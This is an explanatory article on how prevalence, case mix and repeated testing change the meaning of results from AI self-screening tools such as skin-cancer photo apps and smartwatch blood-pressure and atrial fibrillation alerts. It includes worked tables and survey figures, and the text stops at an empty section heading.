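# Overdiagnosis and spectrum bias when AI classifiers are used for self-screening

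## Classifiers that people use to check themselves

A medical classifier is a computer program that takes a measurement of a person, such as a photograph of a mole, a pulse signal from the wrist or a body scan, and sorts it into categories such as "suspicious" and "not suspicious". Most current classifiers are AI systems that learn the patterns associated with each category from large collections of past cases labeled by doctors. Hospitals use them to assist radiologists and dermatologists, and companies also offer them directly to the public. People who use such a test on their own initiative, without referral by a clinician, are self-screening.

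### The route into a specialist clinic

Someone notices that a mole has darkened, worries for a few weeks and sees a general practitioner. The doctor examines it, asks when it changed and whether melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, runs in the family, and sends most such patients home reassured. The rest see a dermatologist, who examines their moles through a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier) and removes the few that still look doubtful. A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope.

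The share of people with cancer rises with each of these steps. The harmless moles that reach the specialist are the ones that look most like cancer, because the general practitioner has already dismissed the plainly harmless ones. Photographs and biopsies accumulate at the specialist stage, so developers tend to find their training and test cases there.

With a phone app, no doctor selects which moles get checked, but a person still has to pick one and photograph it. A watch that monitors the pulse doesn't require even that choice. Cardiologists have traditionally learned of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, because a patient felt palpitations or a nurse happened to take a pulse. The watch checks everyone who wears it, including people who feel well.

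The filters also lose people who are ill. Some never look at their own backs, some get false reassurance from a busy doctor, and some have no doctor. Among Americans who had used AI tools for health information, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so and 18% gave not having a regular provider, according to KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization. For these people, an app does not replace a visit to a general practitioner that they would otherwise have made. This is probably the best argument for self-screening, and it means that an app should sometimes be compared with no care at all.

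Moving a tool out of the clinic changes its effects, even if the code stays the same. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, described how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would treat a hypothetical skin-checking product whose maker wants to offer it directly to patients. The maker would expect people to see a dermatologist after a report suggesting cancer, but the agency thought the change could expose patients to "many new, unconsidered risks" and would require a new submission.

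### Diagnosis, triage and screening

Doctors use tests for several purposes. Diagnosis means finding out which disease explains a complaint that a person already has. Triage means deciding who needs attention and how soon, without determining what is wrong. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms to find disease early.

Triage, screening and diagnosis differ in which mistakes are acceptable. A triage tool in a waiting room can flag many healthy people with little harm if a clinician sees each of them an hour later. Screening covers large numbers of people, few of whom are ill, and every flag on a healthy person starts follow-on care, meaning the visits, tests and treatments that a result sets off. A diagnostic test that leads straight to surgery needs to be right about the people it flags.

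At home, diagnosis, triage and screening overlap. A woman who photographs a mole because it itches wants a diagnosis, but the app gives her a risk rating and perhaps advice to see a doctor, which is triage. If she then photographs all her moles each spring, she is screening. Despite its name, self-screening covers all three, because the term refers to who starts the test, regardless of whether that person has symptoms.

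The difference between active checking and passive monitoring matters at least as much. Someone who photographs a mole is checking actively. They have a question, ask it once and expect an answer. A watch alert comes from passive monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *A look at wearable adoption trends and who's using 'smart' devices* describes Google's Fitbit Air, a $100 wristband without a screen that tracks heart rhythm around the clock and sends alerts about possible atrial fibrillation. The wearer hasn't asked a question and may have forgotten that the wristband has this function.

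Passive monitoring also repeats the test many times, so small error rates add up. If a healthy wearer has a probability *p* of a false alarm in any one week, and the weeks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* weeks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, this is about 5% over a year. Real weeks are not independent, since the same quirk of one person's pulse can set off the alarm repeatedly, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, specificity per reading and specificity per wearer per year are very different numbers, and a reader of a product's claims needs to know which one the company is reporting.

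### One table of 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people each photograph one mole with an app, and a pathologist then examines every mole. The pathologist's examination is the reference standard, the method whose results researchers treat as correct when they measure a test's accuracy. For atrial fibrillation, the usual reference standard is an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, read by a doctor.

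| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App flags the mole | 200 (true positives) | 165 (false positives) | 365 |
| App does not flag it | 50 (false negatives) | 585 (true negatives) | 635 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of the tested group that has the disease at the time of testing, here 250 in 1,000, or 25%.

The columns give the measures that developers usually advertise. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 200 of 250, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 585 of 750, or 78%.

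The rows show how likely a user is to have the disease, given their result. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the disease (200 of 365, or 55%). *Negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged people who do not have it (585 of 635, or 92%). Somebody who gets a warning therefore has a 55% chance of disease. The advertised 80% describes people already known to be ill, but it is easily mistaken for this chance. Both predictive values depend on how many of the 1,000 people were ill to begin with, because each row mixes ill and healthy people.

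The figures in the table are slightly rounded from those for SkinVision, a smartphone app that rates the cancer risk of a photographed skin lesion. DocWire News' *AI-Based Smartphone Apps to Assess Moles Are Missing Skin Cancer Diagnoses* reported a review that covered two studies of the app, with 252 lesions in total, of which 61 (24%) were malignant or premalignant. That prevalence is far higher than one would expect among moles in general. The review estimated sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 78%, but with so few cancers the margins were wide, at 63% to 92% for sensitivity and 67% to 87% for specificity. Within those margins, the table's 200 detected cases could be anywhere from about 158 to 230, and its 165 false alarms from about 98 to 248.

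A single figure for overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, doesn't show how many cancers an app misses. Accuracy in the table is 78.5% (785 of 1,000), but an app that told everybody they were fine would score 75%. One app in the same review, SkinScan, came close to this. When tested on 15 lesions, five of which were melanomas, it had a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, so it was right about ten lesions but missed all five melanomas.

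A classifier normally produces a score, say from 0 to 1, and flags a case when the score is above a *threshold* that the developer chooses. If the maker of the app in the table lowered the threshold so that the app flagged 225 of the 250 people with disease and 300 of the 750 without, sensitivity would rise to 90%, while specificity would fall to 60% and positive predictive value to 43%. The app would be no better or worse at telling moles apart, but it would miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms. The right threshold depends on what happens to people after they are flagged.

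Researchers use the *area under the curve* (AUC) to compare classifiers without choosing a single threshold. They plot sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUC is useful to engineers but of limited use to someone buying a phone app, because the app comes with one threshold, and two classifiers with the same AUC can have quite different sensitivity at the thresholds their apps use.

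### What people use at the end of 2026

Of the AI tools that people consult about their symptoms, general-purpose chatbots now have by far the most users. In June 2026, 51% of US adults used one, up from 49% in February, according to Pew Research Center (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew's report on the same June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 34% ever use them for at least one of eight health reasons. It also found that 25% of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, a form of triage. KFF found that 29% of adults consulted AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

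Most of this use is conversation rather than classification in the strict sense, but the distinction is blurring because chatbots accept pictures and documents. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reported that 13% of US adults had uploaded personal medical information to one. In Tanatarova's *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (2026), a dentist described patients who arrive worried by a chatbot's assessment of a photo of their teeth, where a dark spot that looks like a cavity may only be a stain. False reassurance is harder for a clinic to see because the patient stays at home. Gallup found that 58% of recent users of AI for health had asked about physical symptoms, and that some had skipped a visit because of the advice.

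Dedicated photo apps are an older and smaller category. Researchers searched the Apple and Android stores in late 2023 and examined 41 dermatology apps, none of which had FDA approval (FDAnews, *Dermatology Apps Inconsistent, Not FDA Approved, Says JAMA Study*).

Watches are the main form of passive monitoring. Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* reported that 37% of US adults, roughly 100 million people, owned one in February 2026. TechTarget reported that in a December 2025 survey of 8,000 adults by Rock Health, an investor in digital health, 46% owned some wearable device, nearly always a smartwatch, and 83% of owners wore theirs at least five days a week. Hajek and König (2026), in *Current use of specific wearables and factors that would motivate future use*, found in an online survey that 34.8% of adults aged 18 to 74 in Germany used a wearable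 in January 2026. In each case, the share of people with heart rhythm alerts switched on must be smaller, since some models lack the function and some owners never enable it.

The age pattern in the two Pew surveys deserves a look, because both cancer and atrial fibrillation become much more common with age.

| Age | Use chatbots for health (June 2026) | Have a smartwatch (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
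| 18–29 | 44% | 44% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 32% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 17% | 24% |

Use of chatbots for health is lowest in the age group with the most disease to detect. Income shows the same pattern, with 48% of upper-income adults using them compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Researchers call such differences between people who choose a test and people who do not *self-selection*. Self-selection affects disease prevalence among users and makes them hard to compare with other people.

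Body scans sold to people without symptoms are among the more expensive ways to self-screen. Whole-body MRI images the body from head to thigh or ankle. Radiologists read the images, so it is not mainly an AI product, but its customers, like app users, come without a referral. Davenport, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, estimated that consumer imaging as a whole is worth billions of dollars and has over 100,000 American customers (Davenport (2026), in *Why More Medical Testing Doesn’t Always Make Us Healthier*). The customer figure is probably out of date, because Prenuvo, the market leader, reported reaching 100,000 scans on its own in 2024, at $2,499 each, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial*. Radiology Business calculated that this would mean about $250 million in revenue, in *Whole-body MRI startup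 Prenuvo’s recent ‘milestone’ would mark $250M in revenue*; the company declined to comment. Prenuvo's own study, *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs*, used data from more than 80,000 people without symptoms over the 18 months to June 2025.

Neko Health, a company co-founded by Daniel Ek of Spotify, relies more on software. A visit includes a ten-minute scan, after which AI analyzes the data and reports, among other things, the customer's risk factors for stroke and heart attack, according to Medical Device Network. By July 2026 the company had scanned over 100,000 people in Sweden and the UK, and more than 350,000 had registered, according to company figures in Med-Tech World's *Neko Health secures $700M Series C to expand preventive healthcare platform*. Investors then valued it at nearly $7 billion, about four times its January 2025 valuation, and it announced its first US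 clinic, in New York (Dina (2026), in *Neko Health raises $700M and heads to New York*). Neko has far fewer users than the 100 million smartwatches, but each of them gets far more findings.

### Accuracy and benefit

The reported accuracy of all these products may not hold once the filters are gone. HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts* describes a study of 1,117 skin cases in which the best AI model was right 72.2% of the time and expert dermatologists 74.2%. But those cases included images taken through a dermatoscope, which few people own. The reviewers of SkinVision expected it to perform worse among its intended users than the published figures suggested. Tanatarova reported that in late 2026 researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten AI apps that look for skin cancer in photos and found that none met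 their benchmarks. Some of the gap may come from blurry photographs, and some from the spectrum effect, a change in sensitivity or specificity when the mix of mild, severe and look-alike cases changes.

Even a perfect classifier would also leave open whether more detection helps. Davenport writes that a test helps only if it is accurate, its result changes what the patient or doctor does, and that change leaves the patient better off than no test would have. *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks*, from the radiology society RSNA, reports results for about 160 people scanned in the whole-body MRI program at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York. About 90% had some finding and about 30% needed follow-up for something not inherently worrying, while roughly 1% of the findings were cancer or suspected cancer. Nobody yet knows whether finding those cancers will help the patients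 live longer. Some may be cases of overdiagnosis, the correct detection of disease that would never have caused symptoms or death, and the scan could only harm those patients.

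## How prevalence changes what a positive result means

In the table of 1,000 people, a flag from the skin app meant a 55% chance of disease. That figure holds only for a group in which a quarter of the moles are diseased. If the app performs equally well on a group with a smaller share of diseased moles, the chance falls. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the size of the fall and is simplest to use with odds.

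### From odds before the test to odds after it

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33, and a probability of 50% to odds of 1.

Suppose *N* people take a test and a share *p* of them have the disease. The test correctly flags *N* × *p* × sensitivity people and falsely flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) people. Among everyone flagged, the odds of disease are the correct flags divided by the false ones. *N* cancels, which leaves

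odds after a flag = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The left bracket is the odds of illness before the test. The right bracket is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the test flags ill people than healthy people. For people the test does not flag, the corresponding negative likelihood ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

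With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%, the skin app has a positive likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.22, or 3.64. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.33 by 3.64 gives posterior odds of 1.21, which convert to a probability of 1.21 / 2.21, the 55% in the table. Prevalence affects only the prior odds, so a user who is given the likelihood ratio also needs the prevalence to calculate this probability.

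### The same app in three groups

In this example, three groups of 10,000 people use the app. In the first, 32% have the disease, roughly the prevalence a specialist might see. In the other two, 1% and 0.2% have it, which is closer to the prevalence among people who photograph a mole at home with no particular reason to worry.

| Prevalence | People with disease | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
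|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 3,200 | 2,560 | 1,496 | 63% | 89% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 2,178 | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 16 | 2,196 | 0.7% | 99.95% |

At a prevalence of 0.2%, only one flagged person in 138 has the disease. The number of false alarms is almost the same at 1% and 0.2%, because nearly everyone is healthy in both groups, but there are only a fifth as many cases to find. The negative predictive value in the bottom row is very high mostly because someone in that group already had a 99.8% chance of being healthy before using the app.

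In the bottom row, the positive predictive value would rise only to 0.9% even if the app caught all 20 cases. Raising it substantially would require much higher specificity. With sensitivity still at 80%, one flag in ten would be correct at a specificity of 98.6%, and one in two at 99.84%, which allows 16 false alarms among 9,980 healthy people. A developer could reach these specificities by raising the threshold, but the app would then miss more cancers.

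Viz HCM is software for hospital doctors that checks electrocardiograms for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. The FDA (2025) reports a specificity of 99.1% and a sensitivity of 68.4%. At a prevalence of 0.2%, its positive predictive value is 13.7%, so about six of every seven people it flags don't have the condition. That may be tolerable in a hospital, where a clinician reads the result and decides what to do next.

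Prevalence also affects the predictive value of AI classifiers. Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, trained three kinds of model to detect three conditions in 2,468 participants in a long-running heart study. High blood pressure affected 38% of them, diabetes 26%, and peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) 4%. The simplest model, a logistic regression, had a positive predictive value of 76% for high blood pressure, 63% for diabetes and 18% for peripheral artery disease. Its positive likelihood ratio, calculated from the published figures, was about 5 for all three conditions, so the differences in predictive value came almost entirely from prevalence.

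Overall accuracy, by contrast, rose from 79% for high blood pressure to 96% for artery disease. The logistic regression reached 96% while detecting only 2.4% of the people with artery disease, and a random forest matched that accuracy by flagging nobody. Rarity therefore causes a second problem, because during training the model learns that "no" is nearly always the right answer.

### When the disease is common

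Self-screening does not always belong in the bottom row. High blood pressure, for example, is very common and usually causes no symptoms.

In September 2025 the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that analyzes the optical pulse signal over 30 days and alerts the wearer to possible high blood pressure. It is for adults aged 22 and over who have not been diagnosed with the condition. In Apple's validation study the watch alerted 41.2% of participants who had high blood pressure and 7.7% of those who did not. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives likelihood ratios of 5.35 for an alert and 0.64 for no alert, so an alert multiplies the odds of high blood pressure by more than five and the absence of one lowers them by only about a third.

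Cohen and colleagues applied these ratios to the US population in a February 2026 research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. They used blood pressure data from 3,983 national health survey participants who met the feature's conditions and represent 127 million adults. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, the positive predictive value was 69.1% (with a margin of 63.3% to 74.9%) and the negative predictive value was 79.0% (76.6% to 81.3%). These figures imply that about 29% of the eligible adults had high blood pressure without knowing it. Among 1,000 eligible adults, the watch would correctly alert about 122, falsely alert 54 and give no alert to about 173 who have the condition.

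The result depends heavily on who is wearing the watch. The University of Utah, where the letter's senior author works, breaks the probabilities down by group in *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability*.

| Group | Before the test | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
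| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

These are projections, and the survey did not test the watch on anyone. Cohen and colleagues used the same likelihood ratios for every group, although Apple's study found the alert less sensitive in people under 60. Pew's survey found that smartwatch owners are younger than adults in general, so the share of correct alerts among actual wearers is probably somewhat below 69%.

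Even so, the gap between 69% and 0.7% comes mainly from how common each condition is, because the watch's likelihood ratio is not much better than the skin app's. High blood pressure is common in England too. *Measurement error adjusted prevalence of undiagnosed hypertension in England* put it at 27.7% among people over 40 who reported no diagnosis, before correction for measurement error and with a higher cutoff than the American one. A buyer can therefore learn little about a product's predictive value from the label "screening" without knowing which disease it looks for and in whom.

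When a disease is common, false reassurance becomes a bigger concern than false alarms. A 60-year-old whose watch gives no alert still has about a one in three chance of having high blood pressure. Cohen told MedTech Dive that "the absence of an alert provides limited reassurance", especially in older adults. A watch can also give no alert because it has too little data, and the wearer can't tell this from a negative result. In the validation data in the *Review Summary* (2026) from PMDA, Japan's device regulator, 83 of 1,942 participants had too little data for a result, and 15 of those 83 had high blood pressure.

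A newer classifier from Google narrows this gap. Google Research announced it in November 2026 in *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors*. *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 65.8%, a specificity of 90.0% and a positive predictive value of 80.6% in a trial with 196 participants. Those figures imply that about 39% of the participants had high blood pressure. Among Cohen's eligible adults, 29% of whom have high blood pressure, the predictive value would drop to about 73%. The chance of high blood pressure after a negative result would be about 14%, against 21% for Apple's alert. These estimates are imprecise because the trial was small, but the improvement in reassurance is worth having.

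### A year of alerts

Apple (2025) states that the watch feature evaluates separate, consecutive 30-day windows and that the company set the threshold to favor high specificity. A healthy wearer has a 7.7% chance of a false alert in one window, and a year contains twelve windows. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alert in a year is 62% (1 − 0.923¹²). If the same people set off the alert every time, the chance stays at 7.7%. The true figure lies somewhere in between.

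In a two-year study, Apple followed 187 people without high blood pressure through six evaluation windows. The FDA summary reports a long-term specificity of 86.4%, so about 13.6% of them received at least one false alert, compared with the 38% expected if the windows were independent. Most of those people had one in the first month, and new false alerts tended to become rarer afterwards. The sample is small (the margin for specificity runs from 80.2% to 92.5%), but the result suggests that a person's results are strongly correlated across windows. If later windows added false alerts no faster than the second to sixth did, at most about a fifth of healthy wearers would have had one after a year.

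The correlation makes sense because more than half of the false alerts in Apple's validation study went to people whose blood pressure was raised but just under the cutoff. Those alerts were not entirely wrong, and the people who got them are likely to look borderline again next month.

Other devices do less well. The Japanese study *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after "Possible AF" alerts* followed 3,820 older people with high blood pressure who used a home monitor that records an electrocardiogram. Over three months, 1,700 received at least one notice of possible atrial fibrillation, and doctors who read the recordings confirmed it in 220. Of the 3,600 people without confirmed atrial fibrillation, 41% had received a notice. A false alarm rate of only 0.6% per day would produce this if everyone measured once a day and the days were independent.

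Repeated testing also lowers prevalence among the people left to test. Balayla (2021) pointed out in *On the formalism of the screening paradox* that a successful screening program lowers the prevalence of the disease it looks for, and therefore its own predictive value. On a smaller scale, a wearer who gets no blood pressure alert in the first month has a 21% chance of high blood pressure, down from 29%. Because of that lower starting probability, even if the windows were independent, an alert in the second month would mean about a 59% chance of disease, ten points less than an alert in the first month. A predictive value measured over one window is therefore likely to overstate the predictive value of later ones.

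### How people read a flag

A user who reads the advertised sensitivity as the chance of being ill can greatly overestimate that chance when the condition is rare. This mistake is an example of *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which patients mistook sensitivity for positive predictive value when they judged tests for strep throat and heart attacks. Physicians made the same mistake, and some subtracted specificity from sensitivity and reported the difference. In a standard example, a mammogram has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of the women tested have breast cancer. The chance of cancer after a positive result is about 7%, so an answer of 80% is more than ten times too high.

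One proposed remedy is to state results as counts of people, which psychologists call natural frequencies. "Of 10,000 people like you, the app flags 2,212, and 16 of those have the disease" contains the same information as a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 78% and a prevalence of 0.2%, but leaves the reader much less to work out. Von Felten and colleagues note that counts still require some calculation. An app maker would also have to know how common the disease is among people like the user, which is the number companies find hardest to supply.

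Von Felten and colleagues then tested what happens when the AI also leans toward a rare disease. They recruited 46 people online to judge whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that the three diseases share. Participants gave an answer and could change it after seeing an AI screening tool's advice. Each participant used two versions of the tool, one trained on equal numbers of cases and one on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed version made it harder for participants to judge when to trust the AI and reinforced their own neglect of how rare dengue is. The balanced version helped correct that neglect.

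The sample was small and no one's health was at stake, so the size of the effect at home is unknown. The mechanism still matters for self-screening, because data from specialist clinics also contain too many serious cases. Suppose a classifier trained on the skin app's original mix, a quarter of it diseased, displays "55% risk" for a mole. Correcting this for a user from a group with 1% prevalence means multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new starting odds to the old (0.0101 / 0.333), which gives 3.5%, the same as in the table. A user who sees only the 55% has no way to make this correction, but a company that knew its users' prevalence could make it in one line of code.

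### The case for rethinking false positives

*The Other Side of Bayes* (Shaywitz, 2026) opens with the usual case against broad screening of healthy people. A test with 99% sensitivity and specificity, used on 10,000 people for a disease that affects one in 1,000, produces about 110 positive results, of which about ten are correct. A panel of 10,000 independent tests, each with a false positive rate of only 0.01%, would give more than 60% of healthy people at least one false alarm. Shaywitz, a physician, for years saw Bayes' rule mainly as the reason such screening was so fraught. He now argues that the rule also suggests how to reduce false alarms, because the probability after one result becomes the starting point for the next. If a person's earlier scans, blood tests and pulse data are available, AI could judge each new result against that person's own baseline, and many false alarms would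 disappear.

*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) shows that after *n* independent positive results, the odds of disease are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio to the power *n*. Balayla writes that the probability approaches certainty with repeated positives only if sensitivity exceeds 50%, but by his formula the likelihood ratio only has to exceed 1, which is true of the Apple alert. For the skin app at 0.2% prevalence, it takes five independent flags in a row to raise the chance of disease above 50%.

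Among 10,000 users, 20 of whom have the disease, requiring five flags out of five would find only six or seven cases, with about five false alarms. Requiring at least four flags would find about 15 cases, with 96 false alarms. If the flags are independent, both rules would produce far fewer false alarms than a single photograph, which would produce 2,196.

Repeat results from the same classifier are almost certainly not independent, because whatever makes a harmless mole look suspicious to the software today will still be there tomorrow. Balayla warns that repeats of one test under similar conditions may not count as separate observations, and recommends a different test after a positive result. Apple's two-year data also suggest that repeat results are correlated. The correlation between windows keeps false alerts from accumulating over a year, but it also means that a second alert adds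 little to what the wearer learned from the first.

Shaywitz's better evidence, on the effect of new information, is a retrospective analysis of nearly 30,000 patients at one center. Researchers gave AI models progressively more of each patient's earlier imaging and clinical data to predict prostate cancer that needs attention. Specificity rose from under 30% to over 90% while sensitivity stayed around 90%, which raised the positive likelihood ratio from about 1.3 to 9. At a prevalence of 32%, a positive result would then mean an 81% chance of disease instead of 38%. At a prevalence of 1%, it would mean an 8% chance, so 11 of every 12 people flagged would not have the disease.

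Prostate cancer screening is a simpler example that doesn't involve AI. Men with a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer, often go straight to an MRI scan. An analysis of a Swedish screening trial found that giving them a second blood test, the 4Kscore, before the MRI would have cut MRI scans by 41% and biopsies by 28%, but would have delayed the detection of 4% of significant cancers. Extra data don't always help, though. Shaywitz reports that how fast PSA rises, which researchers had expected to be useful, added little information beyond the PSA level itself.

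Shaywitz's coauthors on a related journal commentary have commercial interests in frequent testing. One is chief scientific officer of the supplement and testing company Thorne, and another has since joined Function Health, which sells health tests to consumers. Shaywitz accepts, however, that the prostate result needs confirmation elsewhere and that context-aware screening must be shown to leave patients better off. A research group in London has only just published its plan for one such check, *CONTEXT-PCa* (Huang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which will test whether clinical context improves AI that reads prostate MRI.

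For self-screening, his argument is strongest where there is a cheap second test that makes different errors from the first. Lin notes that the Apple alert asks the wearer to measure blood pressure at home for seven days and then see a doctor. A cuff makes different errors from an optical sensor on the wrist, so a week of readings can settle most of the doubt for a 25-year-old whose probability of hypertension after an alert is 47%. Someone whose phone has flagged a mole has no comparable home test. The next step is a dermatologist visit, and at 0.2% prevalence the app would send 138 people there for each one with the disease.

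## Why sensitivity and specificity change with the patients tested

Groups that differ in prevalence usually also differ in how advanced the disease is and in what other conditions people without the disease have. These differences change a test's sensitivity and specificity. The calculation for the three groups of 10,000 app users kept both fixed as prevalence changed, and many doctors are taught that they do stay fixed.

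### A belief with sound arithmetic behind it

Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947 to measure how well a diagnostic test works, according to Feinstein in *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*. Teaching texts have since treated them as constants. *How to read a paper*, a guide for doctors, calls them "virtually constant whatever the prevalence". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as "inherently stable", though it notes in parentheses that features of the population may make them vary, which it considers an advanced topic and does not cover.

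A change in prevalence alone does not affect sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease and specificity only from those who do not. If 9,000 more healthy people like the original 750 joined the table of 1,000, prevalence would drop from 25% to 2.5%, but the app would still catch 200 of 250 cases and clear 78% of the healthy people. That specificity depends on the new people being like the original 750, whose moles looked doubtful enough for them to end up in a study. A group of 9,000 people from the street would not be like them, so the app's specificity could be different.

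Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin recount in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016). Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion of the patient "spectrum" led later writers to speak of "spectrum bias", a phrase the two had not used. Mulherin and Miller argued in 2002 for "spectrum effect" instead, and Usher-Smith and colleagues agree, because tests normally perform differently in different patients. A sensitivity measured in hospital patients can be accurate for them, but reporting it as true of the public introduces bias.

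### A weighted average

Suppose the people with a disease fall into subgroups, such as early and advanced cases. The test's overall sensitivity is the average of its sensitivities in the subgroups, weighted by the size of each one:

overall sensitivity = *w*₁ × *Se*₁ + *w*₂ × *Se*₂ + …

Here *w*₁ is the share of people with the disease who belong to subgroup 1, *Se*₁ is the sensitivity in that subgroup, and the shares add up to one. The formula for specificity is the same but uses subgroups of people without the disease. The shares, called the *case mix*, describe the people tested, so a product's overall sensitivity can change without any change to the product.

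We can try this on the validation study for the Apple Watch blood pressure alert because Apple published the counts for each subgroup. The company enrolled 2,229 adults who had never been diagnosed with high blood pressure. They wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day and measured their blood pressure at home with an arm cuff twice a day for 30 days. The average cuff reading was the reference standard. Apple analyzed data from 1,863 participants and excluded the other 366 because they had too little data from the watch or the cuff, or had seriously departed from the protocol.

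| Category | Average cuff reading (mm Hg) | People | Alerts | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | below 120 and below 80 | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated | 120 to 129 and below 80 | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 130 to 134, or 80 to 84 | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 135 or more, or 85 or more | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The share of people alerted rises steadily from the top row to the bottom, with no jump at the threshold that defines hypertension. The watch has only a modest ability to distinguish people with elevated pressure, who do not have hypertension, from people in stage 1, who do.

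Sensitivity is 29.6% in stage 1 hypertension and 53.7% in stage 2. Of the 585 participants with hypertension, 52% were in stage 1 and 48% in stage 2, so the advertised overall sensitivity is 0.52 × 29.6% + 0.48 × 53.7% = 41.2%. Specificity is 95.3% in people with normal blood pressure and 82.8% in people with elevated blood pressure. Of the 1,278 participants without hypertension, 76% had normal pressure and the rest had elevated pressure, so overall specificity is 92.3%.

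Apple recruited one cohort without known risk factors and another at risk because of earlier readings or other factors. The split between stage 1 and stage 2 therefore depends partly on how many people Apple took from each cohort, and Apple does not report separate results for each cohort.

The mix of blood pressures among people who have never had a diagnosis could well be milder than in Apple's study. If 80% of those with hypertension are in stage 1, and 90% of those without it have normal pressure, sensitivity is 0.8 × 29.6% + 0.2 × 53.7%, or 34.4%, and specificity is 0.9 × 95.3% + 0.1 × 82.8%, or 94.0%. The table below adds two other invented groups and applies Apple's rates for each category to all three.

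| Group | Stage 1, as a share of those with hypertension | Elevated, as a share of those without | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's participants | 52% | 24% | 41.2% | 92.3% | 5.3 |
| Milder on both sides | 80% | 10% | 34.4% | 94.0% | 5.7 |
| Crowded around the cutoff | 80% | 40% | 34.4% | 90.3% | 3.5 |
| More severe on both sides | 30% | 40% | 46.5% | 90.3% | 4.8 |

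In the milder group, the watch misses more people with hypertension, but an alert is slightly stronger evidence of hypertension than it was in Apple's study, because there are fewer borderline people to alert by mistake. In the group clustered around the cutoff, the watch both misses more people with hypertension and gives more false alerts. At 29% prevalence, someone in that group who got an alert would have a 59% chance of hypertension, compared with 69% on Apple's own figures. At the extremes, the likelihood ratio of an alert would be 11.3 if everyone with hypertension were in stage 2 and everyone without it had normal pressure, but 1.7 if everyone with it were in stage 1 and everyone without it had elevated pressure. In the second case, the wearer would learn very little from an alert.

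These figures assume that the rate within each category is the same in new people, which is only roughly true. Stage 2 covers everyone from 135 upward, so its severity can differ between groups. Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60 and people with a body mass index below 30, and the age gap seems to remain after adjusting for blood pressure. Apple suggests that older and heavier people may have more advanced disease or blood vessels at higher risk.

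Apple's subgroup results also show how differences in patient mix can look like differences between ethnic groups. Asian participants were younger than the others (43.0 years on average, against 50.9) and had a lower body mass index (27.7 against 30.9). After Apple adjusted for such differences, the alert performed about as well in Asian participants as in everyone else.

### Which way the numbers move

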